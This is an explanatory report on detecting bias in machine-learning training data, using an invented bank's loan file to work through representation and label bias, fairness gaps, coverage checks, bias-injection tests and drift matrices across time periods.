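# Testing for Bias in Training Data: Different Time Periods, Different Sources and Deliberately Biased Data

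## What does it mean for training data to be biased?

A machine-learning model is a program that works out its rules from recorded examples, known as its training data. People call training data biased when the examples leave out, over-count or misrecord some of the people the model will deal with, or reflect an existing unfairness that the model then repeats. The consequences appear wherever organisations use predictions to sort people, including in credit, hiring, medicine and criminal justice. Under recent regulation, including the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems are expected to look for such biases, but Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that the regulation does not specify how to do this in practice.

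The definitions below use the example of an invented bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a personal loan. The bank has a file of 1,000 past loans. For each loan, the file holds features (income, debts, occupation, postcode, years at the current address) and a label, which is the outcome the model should learn to predict (repaid or defaulted). The bank's analysts split the file at random into three sets. They fit several versions of the model to the training set of 600 loans and pick the version that does best on the validation set of 100. They don't use the remaining 300 loans, the test set, until they have made their choice, so that the final score measures how well the model does on loans that were not used to fit or choose it. The target population is everyone on whom the bank will use the model, which here means the people who will apply over the next few years.

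All 300 test loans come from the same file as the 600 training loans. If that file omits some people or records them wrongly, the test set has the same defect, so a good test score is no evidence against it.

### Where the errors get in

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, object to the phrase "the data is biased" because it treats data as fixed and separate from the process that produced it. They trace that process from data collection to daily use and identify seven points where harm can enter. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise while people generate the data. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one rule to groups for whom the same input means different things. Learning bias comes from a training objective that widens differences in performance, and evaluation bias from a benchmark that does not represent the people the model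 will be used on. Deployment bias arises when someone uses a model for a purpose it was not built for, such as an employer using a bank's repayment score to screen job candidates. This report focuses on the first three, though the other four can produce the same symptoms.

Representation bias means that the training data contain too few examples from some part of the target population for the model to learn that part well. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it do worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in a photograph from Pakistan or India.

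Uneven collection is the obvious cause, but a flawless random sample can have the same effect. Suppose that 5% of the bank's future applicants are seasonal workers, whose income arrives in four months of the year. A random draw of 600 loans will contain about 30 of theirs, and if one in five defaults, there will be about six defaults from which to learn the signs of trouble in a seasonal worker's accounts. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the framework, states the problem formally. Training searches for the function f that minimises the average loss E[J(f(x), y)] over the training distribution, where x stands for the features, y for the label and J for the penalty on a wrong prediction. Statisticians call a difference between that distribution and the true one selection bias. Even without selection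 bias, f is less certain for the 5% because the sample contains so few examples of them.

Averaging errors over all applicants makes the problem worse. A 40% error rate among seasonal workers adds only two percentage points to the overall error rate, so training the model to classify them correctly does little to reduce it. The bank would have to deliberately make its sample less representative by including more seasonal workers than their share of applicants, since a more representative sample would not help.

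Having few examples of a group in the training data may do less harm than people assume. When Ceccon and colleagues removed some of the disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets, the difference in treatment between groups barely changed in most of them. Presumably a model can learn about a small group from a large one as long as the same features predict the same outcome in both.

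Sampling bias occurs when the way data is collected tends to over-represent some cases relative to the target population. It is hard to avoid in lending because a bank learns whether someone repaid only if it granted the loan. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) discuss this problem as selective labels in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. If loan officers used to reject nearly everyone without a long credit history, the bank's data includes very few such people, and those few are ones an officer found unusually convincing. The bank could extrapolate from the borrowers it has, or assume that everyone it refused would have defaulted. Mitchell and colleagues consider the second kind of assumption convenient for modelling but unlikely to hold.

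Measurement bias occurs when a dataset includes people but describes them inaccurately. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so a bank uses a stand-in, such as a credit score or a record of past repayments, which may be less accurate for one group than for another. Mitchell and colleagues use the example of immigrant communities that, at least historically, did more of their borrowing informally. A record that counts only loans from formal institutions understates how reliably their members have repaid. When the recorded outcome is systematically wrong in a way that disadvantages one group, the error is called label bias. Our bank's data would have label bias if clerks posted cash payments late and marked some of them as defaults, and if customers born abroad paid in cash more often. Random errors matter less because, as Suresh and Guttag note, with enough data a model still converges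 on what it would have learned from correct measurements, whereas an error tied to a group does not average out.

Whether bias comes from sampling or from measurement determines which remedies can work. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. Her co-worker has a model that rates job candidates and underrates women. He also adds more data on women, but his model doesn't improve because its labels are ratings by human assessors, and the same kind of assessor rated the new candidates. In the framework's notation, a function s selects people from the population, while r and t turn their real characteristics and outcomes into recorded features and labels. Collecting more data changes only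 s, so the new labels still contain the error introduced by t.

A proxy is a feature, or a set of features, that predicts a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age for which unequal treatment is legally restricted or otherwise of concern. (Suresh and Guttag use "proxy" differently, for any stand-in measure.) Deleting the protected attribute from the data achieves little because the remaining features usually also encode it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this deletion "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. For example, postcode and years at the current address may together predict fairly well who was born abroad. Even a perfectly accurate proxy can cause harm when the labels are biased against a group, because the model can use the proxy to reproduce that bias for the group's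 members. Analysts can measure how strongly a proxy predicts the protected attribute.

### When the data and the world part ways

The bank's file also goes out of date, and it comes from one place. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a change in the joint distribution P(x, y) of features and labels, and classifies shifts by which part of that distribution changes.

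In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes, while P(y | x), the chance of each outcome for a given set of features, stays the same. Suppose a bank opens a branch in a university town and its applicants become younger and poorer, but a person with a given income and debts is as likely to repay as before. In prior probability shift, or label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes, while P(x | y) stays the same. This can result from how someone assembled the data. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on a medical study with equal numbers of healthy and infected people, then used on the general population. A bank causes the same kind of shift if it fills half its training data with defaulters to have enough of them. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term covariate shift for problems where the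 features cause the outcome, and prior probability shift for problems where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between the inputs and the label, while P(x) stays the same. For example, when interest rates rise, borrowers with the same income and debts default more often. The relation also changes if the bank starts counting a loan as defaulted after 60 days in arrears instead of 90.

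Incoming loan applications don't reveal concept shift, because the applications themselves have not changed, only their relation to the outcome. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) demonstrates this using models for tabular data and a detector that monitors their inputs. Permuting the labels of a test batch destroyed the model's accuracy, but the detector's reading was no higher than with no shift. Changing the label frequencies barely affected accuracy, yet the detector registered the change wherever it noticeably shifted the inputs. Such a detector can therefore flag a harmless change and miss one that ruins accuracy. This is a problem for lending because it relies on tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes are prevalent in such data, because tables omit variables that matter, while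 in image recognition it is mostly the inputs that change.

Real changes can involve more than one kind of shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants wear Oxfords, so using the model has changed both the inputs and what Oxfords indicate about repayment. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also shows that the usual measure of concept shift becomes ill-defined when the two datasets do not cover the same cases. For example, if no past borrower was over 70, there is no earlier repayment rate for that group to compare with a later one.

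Sampling bias and shift are easy to confuse. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat biased selection of cases as one cause of shift, along with changes of time or place, rather than as a type of shift.

### Two gaps, worked out by hand

Measuring how unequally a model treats two groups requires a number. Suppose the bank runs its finished model on the 300 test loans, of which 200 went to people born in the country and 100 to people born abroad. A positive prediction means the model would approve the loan.

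| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in the test set | 200 | 100 |
| Recorded as repaid | 160 | 70 |
| of these, model approves | 144 | 49 |
| Recorded as defaulted | 40 | 30 |
| of these, model approves | 16 | 6 |
| All approvals | 160 | 55 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference in the share of each group that receives a positive prediction. The model approves 160 of 200 people born in the country, or 80%, and 55 of 100 born abroad, or 55%. The gap is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25.

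The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people who repaid that the model approves. The model approves 144 of the 160 repayers in the first group (90%) and 49 of the 70 in the second (70%), so the gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about six percentage points, because the smaller group has only 70 repayers.

Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equal opportunity as a criterion, criticized demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving creditworthy applicants in one group and picking at random in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, a model that makes no mistakes can fail it. A perfect model would approve exactly the 160 and the 70 who repaid, which are 80% and 70% of their groups. Its demographic parity gap would be 0.10, while its equal opportunity gap would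 be zero.

But equal opportunity relies on the recorded labels being correct, as do most statistical measures of model bias, according to *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020). Suppose ten of the 30 recorded defaulters born abroad had in fact repaid, in cash, and the model turned down all ten. The true share of repayers approved in that group is then 49/80, about 61%, and the true gap is 0.29, but the bank's analysts would still report 0.20. The demographic parity gap stays at 0.25 because it doesn't use the labels. Ceccon and colleagues prefer it for this reason where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain. They favour equal opportunity where the labels are sound and a missed positive has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis.

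### One word for several things

Much confusion in this literature comes from using the word "bias" for at least three different ideas. *Bias Mitigation*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, lists eleven biases under data alone.

Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) contrast it with random error, which balances out on average. Statistical bias can occur without anyone being prejudiced. Sampling bias and label bias are both types of statistical bias, and an analyst who knew the truth could in principle measure either.

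Social bias is an objectionable feature of the world that accurate data reproduce. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. If people born abroad default on loans more often because employers pay them less for the same work, complete and correct data will show it. Mitchell and colleagues would call such data statistically unbiased but normatively biased. Comparing the data with the world cannot reveal the problem, because the two match, so someone has to judge what the world ought to look like. The model's purpose also matters. *Bias in Machine Learning* notes that a model meant to predict a prejudiced bank's decisions should reproduce the prejudice, whereas one meant to advise the bank should not.

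Two datasets can differ even when both are correct. For example, lending data from a university town and a retirement town will show different ages, incomes and default rates, and both may be accurate. The Turing guide calls this "population bias" when the group a model is trained on differs from the people it is used on. The difference alone doesn't show which dataset is biased, because that depends on whom the model is for. The retirement-town data is a fair sample for a lender to pensioners but a poor one for a lender to students.

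### Three kinds of test

An analyst can compare the data with the population they are meant to represent. The bank could check its 1,000 loans against a census or its own full list of applications to see whether each group appears in the right proportion and has correct entries. This can reveal sampling bias, and also label bias if there is a second, more accurate record of outcomes. The comparison requires a reliable source outside the data.

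Running one algorithm on data from different periods or sources tests whether what a model learned in one setting holds in another. If a model trained on loans from 2019 scores worse on loans from 2024, the drop is evidence of a shift that matters for prediction. The score alone does not show which dataset is closer to the target population, or whether either is faulty.

In bias injection, the analyst deliberately adds errors to the data, for instance by changing a fifth of the "repaid" labels of borrowers born abroad to "defaulted", and then measures how much the gaps between groups change. Because the analyst knows the size of the error, this is the only test that can show how strongly the error affects the outputs and whether a detector or a correction works. It does not measure how much bias the data already contained. When Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased", they mean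 only that they drew the data at random from the original dataset and added no bias.

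## How can missing or misrecorded groups be found in a dataset?

Finding missing groups starts with choosing a reference population. A bank could compare its loan file with a census of adults in its area or with last year's applications, including the refused ones. Suppose people born abroad make up 15% of adults in the area and 12% of applicants, and receive 12% of loans. Their share of loans matches their share of applications but is lower than their share of the adult population, perhaps because people who expect a refusal don't apply. Which comparison matters depends on whom the bank means to serve.

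Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, treat the choice of reference population as normative. Their index scores how closely a survey's respondents match the world's population, counting every person equally. They accept that a survey on AI governance could reasonably weight countries by regulatory influence instead. References also go out of date (Hadfield and Konya's benchmark for religion is from 2010), and they can have the same gap the analyst is looking for. If a census undercounts recent migrants, a loan file with few recent migrants will look complete when compared with it. Data from social media or online questionnaires make especially poor references because, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, they represent only the users of a particular platform.

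### Comparing the shares

In an invented example, a lender has 5,000 loan records. People born abroad make up 12% of its applicants but only 300 of the records, or 6%. A proportional sample would contain 600 such people.

Chance alone produces some shortfall, so the next step is to work out how much. If every record had a 12% chance of belonging to the group, the count would vary around 600 with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 23. The actual count is 13 standard deviations too low, which rules out chance for practical purposes. In a file of 50 records, finding three people from the group instead of six is the same halving, but a fair draw gives three or fewer about one time in seven. (This calculation treats the 12% as exact. If it is an estimate from another sample, the analyst needs a test that compares two samples.)

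In very large files, by contrast, a test can detect differences too small to matter to most people. Among five million records, a share of 11.9% would be almost seven standard deviations below an expected 12%. The analyst should therefore report the size of the difference as well as the test result.

To compare several groups at once, Hadfield and Konya use the total variation distance, ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ is a group's share of the sample and qᵢ its share of the population. This is the fraction of the sample that would have to change groups to match the population. For the lender it is ½(0.06 + 0.06) = 0.06. Their index is one minus this distance, so the lender scores 0.94, and they rate anything above 0.8 as excellent. The score is excellent even though half of a group is missing, because the group is small. The problem is much easier to see from each group's ratio pᵢ/qᵢ, which is 0.5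 for the group with missing members.

### Checking combinations of attributes

A dataset can match the population on each attribute separately and still miss groups defined by two or three attributes together. Across seven waves of a global survey about AI, Hadfield and Konya found an average representativeness score of 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but 0.34 for country, gender and age combined. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because about 1,000 respondents can't fill all 2,699 combinations, and even an ideal sample would have scored only 0.79.

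*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) proposes a systematic search for groups with too few records. It calls a combination of attribute values a pattern, for example "Hispanic and widowed" with sex and age left open. A pattern's coverage is the number of records that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if that number falls below a threshold, which a common rule of thumb sets at about 30. If there are too few widowed Hispanics, there are also too few widowed Hispanic women, so the search reports only the most general uncovered patterns and skips the narrower ones within them. The search can still take very long, because the number of these general patterns can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

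They tried this on Compas, a dataset of 6,889 people with criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica published as part of an investigation into racial bias in risk scores. They used sex, age band, race and marital status, with a threshold of ten. Each value met the threshold on its own, but the search found 65 of these most general gaps, 19 of which involved two attributes. The data included two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended several times.

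Asudeh and colleagues then tested whether low coverage affects predictions. They trained a decision tree to predict reoffending and tested it on 20 Hispanic women. With no Hispanic women in the training data, accuracy for this group was below 50%. It rose as they increased the number to 20, 40, 60 and 80, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%, so the problem could not be detected from that figure alone. With only 20 test cases, though, each prediction changes the group's accuracy by five percentage points, so the experiment is weak evidence for any particular threshold.

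Some gaps are harmless. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey, describes an experiment in which classifiers were trained to tell whether a point lay inside the outline of a cat. When the experimenters removed the training points around one ear, the classifiers' boundary ran straight across the gap, and they missed 54% of the cat's points in that area, compared with under 5% overall. When the experimenters removed a patch far from the outline, performance there differed from the rest by only about 4%. In loan data, a cell with few records probably does harm only if repayment depends on different things there than in neighbouring cells.

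Coverage and population share are separate requirements. The lender's 300 borrowers are well above the coverage threshold of 30, but only half as many as their share of the population requires. A rare group can also have the right share but too few records to learn from. A stricter standard, the representation rate, requires groups of nearly equal size. At a rate of 0.8, a file of 1,000 people would need at least 445 women. A sample can't meet that standard and also match a population in which one group is 12%.

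Combining attributes also quickly leaves few people in each group. Splitting the 300 borrowers by sex, four age bands and five regions gives 40 groups with an average of 7.5 people each. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which of the small groups matter. In the Compas dataset, Asudeh and colleagues ruled out combinations such as married people under 20, then computed which records to collect, taking into account that one new person can fill several gaps.

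### What 300 records can support

If the lender keeps 30% of its records for the test set, that set will include about 90 borrowers born abroad. If 63 of them (70%) repaid and the model approves 44 of those 63, its approval rate for repayers in this group is 70%. The 95% confidence interval is 58% to 80% by Wilson's method, which the statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) applies to rates of this kind. A ten-point gap between this group and everyone else could therefore easily be noise. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a study of the EU AI Act's accuracy requirement, warns that if a test sample under-represents a subgroup, the overall score and the stated confidence in it may not hold for that subgroup.

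Some groups are too small for any difference in approval rates to be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the limits in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a model refuses half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals for the difference to be significant. If it refuses 90% of applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, even if the model refused all of them. They use a standard large-sample test when there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group, and a Bayesian test otherwise.

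The lender may not be able to find 300 more past borrowers, so it might reweight the ones it has. Each record gets the weight q/p, which is 0.12/0.06 = 2 for people born abroad and 0.88/0.94, or about 0.94, for the rest. Averages over the whole file, such as the default rate, then reflect the population's mix of groups. Reweighting loses some precision, which is measured by the design effect, Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ. Here it is 1.06, so the loss is small, and the 5,000 weighted records give about the same precision as 4,700 from a proportional sample. With 30 records from people born abroad instead of 300, each would count 20 times, the design effect would be 3.2, and the file would be only about as precise as a proportional sample of 1,570.

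Reweighting does not change estimates within the group. All 300 records have the same weight, so the model still approves 44 of 63 repayers, with the same wide interval. Reweighting also cannot add records to an empty cell. It assumes that the 300 people in the file resemble the 300 who are missing. If loan officers approved only the most convincing applicants born abroad, or if clerks recorded some of these borrowers' cash payments as defaults, doubling the weights doubles the influence of those errors.

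Weights can also fail to affect the trained model. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights influence deep neural networks early in training, but that the effect fades if the networks can classify all their training data correctly. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading on a standard set of images, but also reports that weights remained effective for traditional models.

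Changing the actual mix of records also has inconsistent effects. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Accuracy on chest X-rays of older patients was the same whether or not the model had trained on any. Accuracy on skin images from one particular source was almost 10% lower if the training data had none from that source. The paper suggests that the mix matters when the pre-trained model already represents the two groups very differently. It supports this with correlations across four datasets and a proof for the case where only the model's last layer is retrained, so a lender would be wise to test the effect on its own model before paying for more data.

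### When nobody recorded the group

All these checks require knowing who belongs to which group, and that information is often missing from the file. Even a modest number of blanks can make the comparison useless. If the lender had 300 borrowers known to be born abroad and 400 with no recorded country of birth, the true share born abroad could be anywhere from 6% to 14%, a range that includes the expected 12%. Deleting the incomplete records is risky because, according to Schwartz and colleagues, missing entries are often not random and may be more common in marginalised populations.

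Analysts sometimes infer a missing attribute instead of asking people for it. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) describes BISG, which estimates race and ethnicity from surname and location, and also discusses inference from images. Such guesses can harm people, such as by misgendering them. Asking directly can also be dangerous, since a list of people's sexual orientations could expose them to persecution in some countries.

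Errors in inferring who belongs to a group also tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose a method correctly identifies 80% of the 300 borrowers born abroad and wrongly adds 3% of the other 4,700. The inferred group has 240 real members and 141 others. If the model approves 55% of people born abroad and 80% of everyone else, the true gap is 25 percentage points, but the analyst will measure about 15. This assumes that the method's mistakes are unrelated to who gets approved. If they are related, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

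### Three measures computed from the data alone

Counting people can't show whether their records are correct. Ceccon and colleagues propose three measures that don't require a second, unbiased dataset, one each for underrepresentation, label bias and proxies. The measures compare an advantaged group a with a disadvantaged group d.

The representation difference is the gap between the two groups' shares of the data:

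RD = Pr(s = a) − Pr(s = d),

where s is the protected attribute. For the lender it is 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88. A perfectly proportional file would score 0.76, so the number still means little without a reference population.

The separation difference is meant to detect label bias. It relies on the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The analyst trains an ordinary classifier on the data and computes this probability for four pairings. Write AUC(a, d) for the chance that a positive case from group a outscores a negative case from group d, and so on. Then

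SD = ½ { [AUC(a, d) − AUC(d, a)] + [AUC(a, a) − AUC(d, d)] }.

Suppose a model scores a repayer born in the country above a defaulter born abroad 90% of the time, but scores a repayer born abroad above a defaulter born in the country only 70% of the time. When both borrowers come from the same group, it scores the repayer higher 84% of the time in one group and 76% in the other. SD is the average of these two differences, ½(0.20 + 0.08) = 0.14. The idea is that wrong labels make a group's outcomes harder to separate. If clerks mark repaid loans as defaults, the group's recorded defaulters include people whose finances look like those of repayers.

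To check for proxies, the analyst trains a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features and calculates its AUC, which Ceccon and colleagues call sAUC. Accuracy would be misleading because a classifier that labels everyone "born in the country" would be right for 94% of the lender's records. In seven datasets, two of which consist of medical images, sAUC ranged from 0.68 to almost 1.

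To check the measures, Ceccon and colleagues injected each kind of bias in increasing amounts and recalculated all three. The training and test data had the same bias, as they would for an analyst with no clean test set.

| Measure | Bias injected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| RD | Removing up to 95% of the disadvantaged group | Rose in every dataset |
| SD | Changing up to 95% of the group's positive labels to negative | Rose in nearly every dataset, but barely on Compas |
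| sAUC | Adding a feature increasingly correlated with the protected attribute | Rose in every dataset |

Each measure stayed roughly flat under the other two biases, although SD and sAUC became erratic when very few people from the disadvantaged group were left. The results for RD and sAUC are almost guaranteed. RD is calculated from group sizes, so removing people has to change it, and a classifier given a near-copy of the protected attribute will predict that attribute well. SD's success was less certain, and it more or less failed on Compas.

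The formula may be part of the reason. Suppose the features reveal nothing about group membership, and repayers look alike in both groups, as do defaulters. Changing some "repaid" labels in group d to "defaulted" then lowers AUC(d, d) and AUC(a, d) by the same amount, because the group's recorded defaulters now include people who look like repayers. The first drop raises SD and the second reduces it, so SD stays the same. SD therefore needs proxies for group membership to detect label bias, and Compas has weak ones, with an sAUC of 0.69. This can't be the whole explanation, since SD did rise on Folktables, a dataset of US census records with an sAUC of 0.68.

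Research on medical images also suggests that label bias is harder to locate when groups are hard to tell apart. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, wrong labels for one scanner manufacturer's images changed the model's internal features mainly for those images, while wrong labels for an artificial group that the model couldn't distinguish changed the features for all images. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) concludes that how easily a model can separate the groups determines whether label bias appears as a gap between them or as a general loss of performance. A measure that compares groups is likely to miss the general loss.

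### The Data Bias Profile and its limits

Ceccon and colleagues report the three numbers together as a Data Bias Profile, which they propose including in a dataset's documentation. The profile of Adult, a dataset for predicting income from the 1994 US census, shows considerable label bias and very strong proxies when marital status is the protected attribute. Folktables, where the task is to predict employment and the protected attribute is race, scores low on both. The profiles suggest that removing the strongest proxy would make a model trained on Adult fairer and change little for Folktables. Experiments matched both predictions, though two datasets illustrate the profile's use more than they test it. The profile handles only attributes with two groups. It also has no thresholds for how much bias is too much, so for now it is useful mainly for comparing datasets.

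A high SD isn't proof of label bias either. The original Adult data had no injected bias, and incomes may just be harder to predict for unmarried people. Ceccon and colleagues admit that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from accurate data in which the groups really differ. The injection experiments don't resolve this, since they involve only added errors.

Another option is to look for individual bad labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates how much each training record contributes to the model's mistakes on test cases and flags the records that contribute most. The method detected labels that the researchers had deliberately flipped in sets of handwritten digits and chest X-rays. But if the test labels have the same bias, the model will appear to make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer to trace.

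A label can mislead even when every entry in a dataset is correct. Schwartz and colleagues cite models that used past medical costs to predict who would need care. These models badly underestimated the needs of groups with poor access to health care, including African Americans, because people who can't get treatment have low bills. Ceccon and colleagues recommend comparing several possible labels for this reason. Comparing costs with a measure of illness would have shown the discrepancy.

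The lender can check most directly by comparing recorded defaults with actual payments. It could draw 100 recorded defaults at random from each group and trace them in its cash ledger. If 12 of the loans to people born abroad turned out to have been repaid, compared with two of the other 100, the difference would be almost three standard errors. This would be evidence of label bias that no statistic calculated from the loan file could provide.

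## What does testing one algorithm on different time periods reveal?

A loan file usually covers several years, and comparing its overall make-up with a population ignores the date of each loan. Suppose the lender's 5,000 records are spread evenly across 2021 to 2024. If the lender splits them at random into training and test sets, each year supplies about a quarter of both. The test score then measures how well a model trained on all four years predicts other loans from those years, but the lender needs to know how well it will predict loans in 2025.

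A random split is sound if the records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) gives an early example of what can go wrong otherwise. In a handwriting-recognition competition held by NIST, the training samples came from Census workers and the official test samples from high-school students. Systems with an error rate below 1% on held-out samples from the training source did substantially worse on the students' writing. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later built the MNIST dataset by spreading both groups across the training and test sets. This made the two sets alike, but it also removed the evidence that the systems had trouble with new writers. Shuffling a loan file before splitting it likewise spreads its years across both sets, which hides any trouble a model has with new years.

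The lender could instead train the model on data from 2021 to 2023 and test it on data from 2024. That is closer to real use, but it gives only one score. If the score is low, the lender can't tell whether the model is out of date or 2024 was a hard year to predict.

### Building a drift matrix

A drift matrix is a table of scores with training periods as rows and test periods as columns. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) build one by cutting a dataset's timeline into periods and splitting each period's records once into a training set (70%) and a test set (30%). They then use the same algorithm to train one model per period on the training records from that period and all earlier ones, much as a lender might retrain every year on all its data. They score every model on every period, using only the test set for periods the model has trained on and all the records for later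 periods, since the model has seen none of them.

For the lender, the result might look like this (the accuracies, in per cent, are invented):

| Trained on loans through | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 84 | 81 | 78 | 72 |
| 2022 | 84 | 83 | 80 | 74 |
| 2023 | 83 | 83 | 82 | 76 |
| 2024 | 83 | 82 | 82 | 78 |

Write Mᵢⱼ for the score of the model trained through period i when tested on period j. The diagonal cells Mᵢᵢ (84, 83, 82 and 78) are each model's score on the latest period it trained on. They average 81.75%. The six cells to the right of the diagonal are scores on periods that were still in the future when training stopped, and they average 76.8%. Holzinger and Colletti call the difference decay:

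Decay = mean of Mᵢᵢ − mean of Mᵢⱼ for j > i.

Here it is 4.9 points. A conventional test score is like the scores on the diagonal, where the training and test data come from the same period, but a model in use handles data from after its training period, as in the future cells.

Reading down a column shows whether newer training data help. Accuracy on 2024 data rises from 72% to 78% as the training data get closer to that year. But the model trained through 2024 also has four times as many records as the one trained through 2021, so some of the improvement could come from quantity alone. The lender could check this by training every model on the same number of records.

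### Portraits, reviews and research papers

For their longest matrix, Holzinger and Colletti used 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks, dating from 1905 to 2013, to predict each student's recorded sex. They trained 12 networks from scratch and tested nine image models that other developers had already trained on large photograph collections, fitting only a new final layer to the portraits. Convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image, were the most accurate. A simple network that treats the image as a list of pixel values was the steadiest.

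| Model | Accuracy in its own period | Accuracy on later years | Points lost | Share of accuracy above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 14 | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-S (pre-trained) | 80% | 71% | 9 | 31% |
| Small simple network | 69% | 62% | 7 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S (pre-trained) | 66% | 58% | 8 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the details that make a network accurate are also the most specific to their period, so they are the first to stop being useful when hairstyles, clothes and image quality change. They looked at which pixels most affected the predictions. The convolutional network relied mainly on a small area around the eyes, while the simple network used the whole frame, including the background.

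The last column of the table weakens the claim that the simple network is more robust. The two classes are about equal in size, so guessing gives roughly 50% accuracy. The convolutional network started 43 points above that and lost about a third of that margin, while the simple network started 19 points above and lost slightly more than a third. The convolutional network was also still far more accurate on later years, so choosing a model only by how little its accuracy fell would mean choosing one of the least accurate.

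The ranking also depends on the last year of training data. The pre-trained models lost fewer points than the convolutional networks across the whole matrix, but when training data ran through 1944, the pre-trained models lost 21 points on average and the convolutional networks lost 17. Some cells are also very noisy. Every accuracy for 1905 is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the test set for that year had only a few portraits.

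Amazon reviews offer better evidence that a model can be more accurate than another in its own period but less accurate later. The task was to predict a review's star rating from its text, with a squared error that counts each star level equally. Recurrent networks, which read the words in order, had lower errors in their own period than a simpler network that averages the words regardless of order. When both had trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, the recurrent networks did worse on later reviews, with an average error of 1.10 against 0.99. With training through the first half of 2017, the recurrent networks again had the lower error, at 0.79 against 0.82.

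The losses were much smaller on research papers. Holzinger and Colletti had the models assign papers from 2000 to 2025 in the online repository arXiv to seven subject categories, using their titles and abstracts. Most models' AUC fell from around 98% to 95%, whatever their design. That can still be a considerable loss, because the chance of ranking a paper that doesn't belong to a category above one that does rose from about 2% to 5%.

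The test was also easier than it looks, because all the networks trained for this task started from word representations produced by RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. A classifier "trained through 2000" therefore used patterns learned from much later text. Holzinger and Colletti give RoBERTa's earlier exposure to the vocabulary as a reason for the small losses. A lender that uses a pre-trained model in a historical test has the same problem, because the model may contain information from after the period it is supposed to represent.

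### Harder data or an older model?

In the lender's matrix, the model trained on 2021 drops 12 points, from 84% on 2021 data to 72% on 2024 data. The model trained through 2024 reaches only 78% on 2024 data, so six of the 12 points are due to 2024 being harder to predict, and updating the model would not have recovered them. The other six are due to the model's age.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, make the same comparison with a ratio:

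g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

where A(t, τ) is the accuracy of a model trained on period t and tested on period τ. The denominator is the accuracy of a fresh model, trained on the target period itself. They cap the ratio at 1 for cases where the old model does better than the fresh one. For the lender it is 72/78, or 0.92. Their temporal adaptation score summarises this over several future periods, dividing the old model's average accuracy by that of the fresh models.

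They applied it to the yearbook portraits, starting in 1930. Around 1970, one model scored about 99% on its own period and 77% on later ones, but its adaptation score of about 90% suggests that this drop overstates its failure to generalise. The score implies that fresh models would have averaged only about 86% on the later portraits, so roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder data and nine from the model's age.

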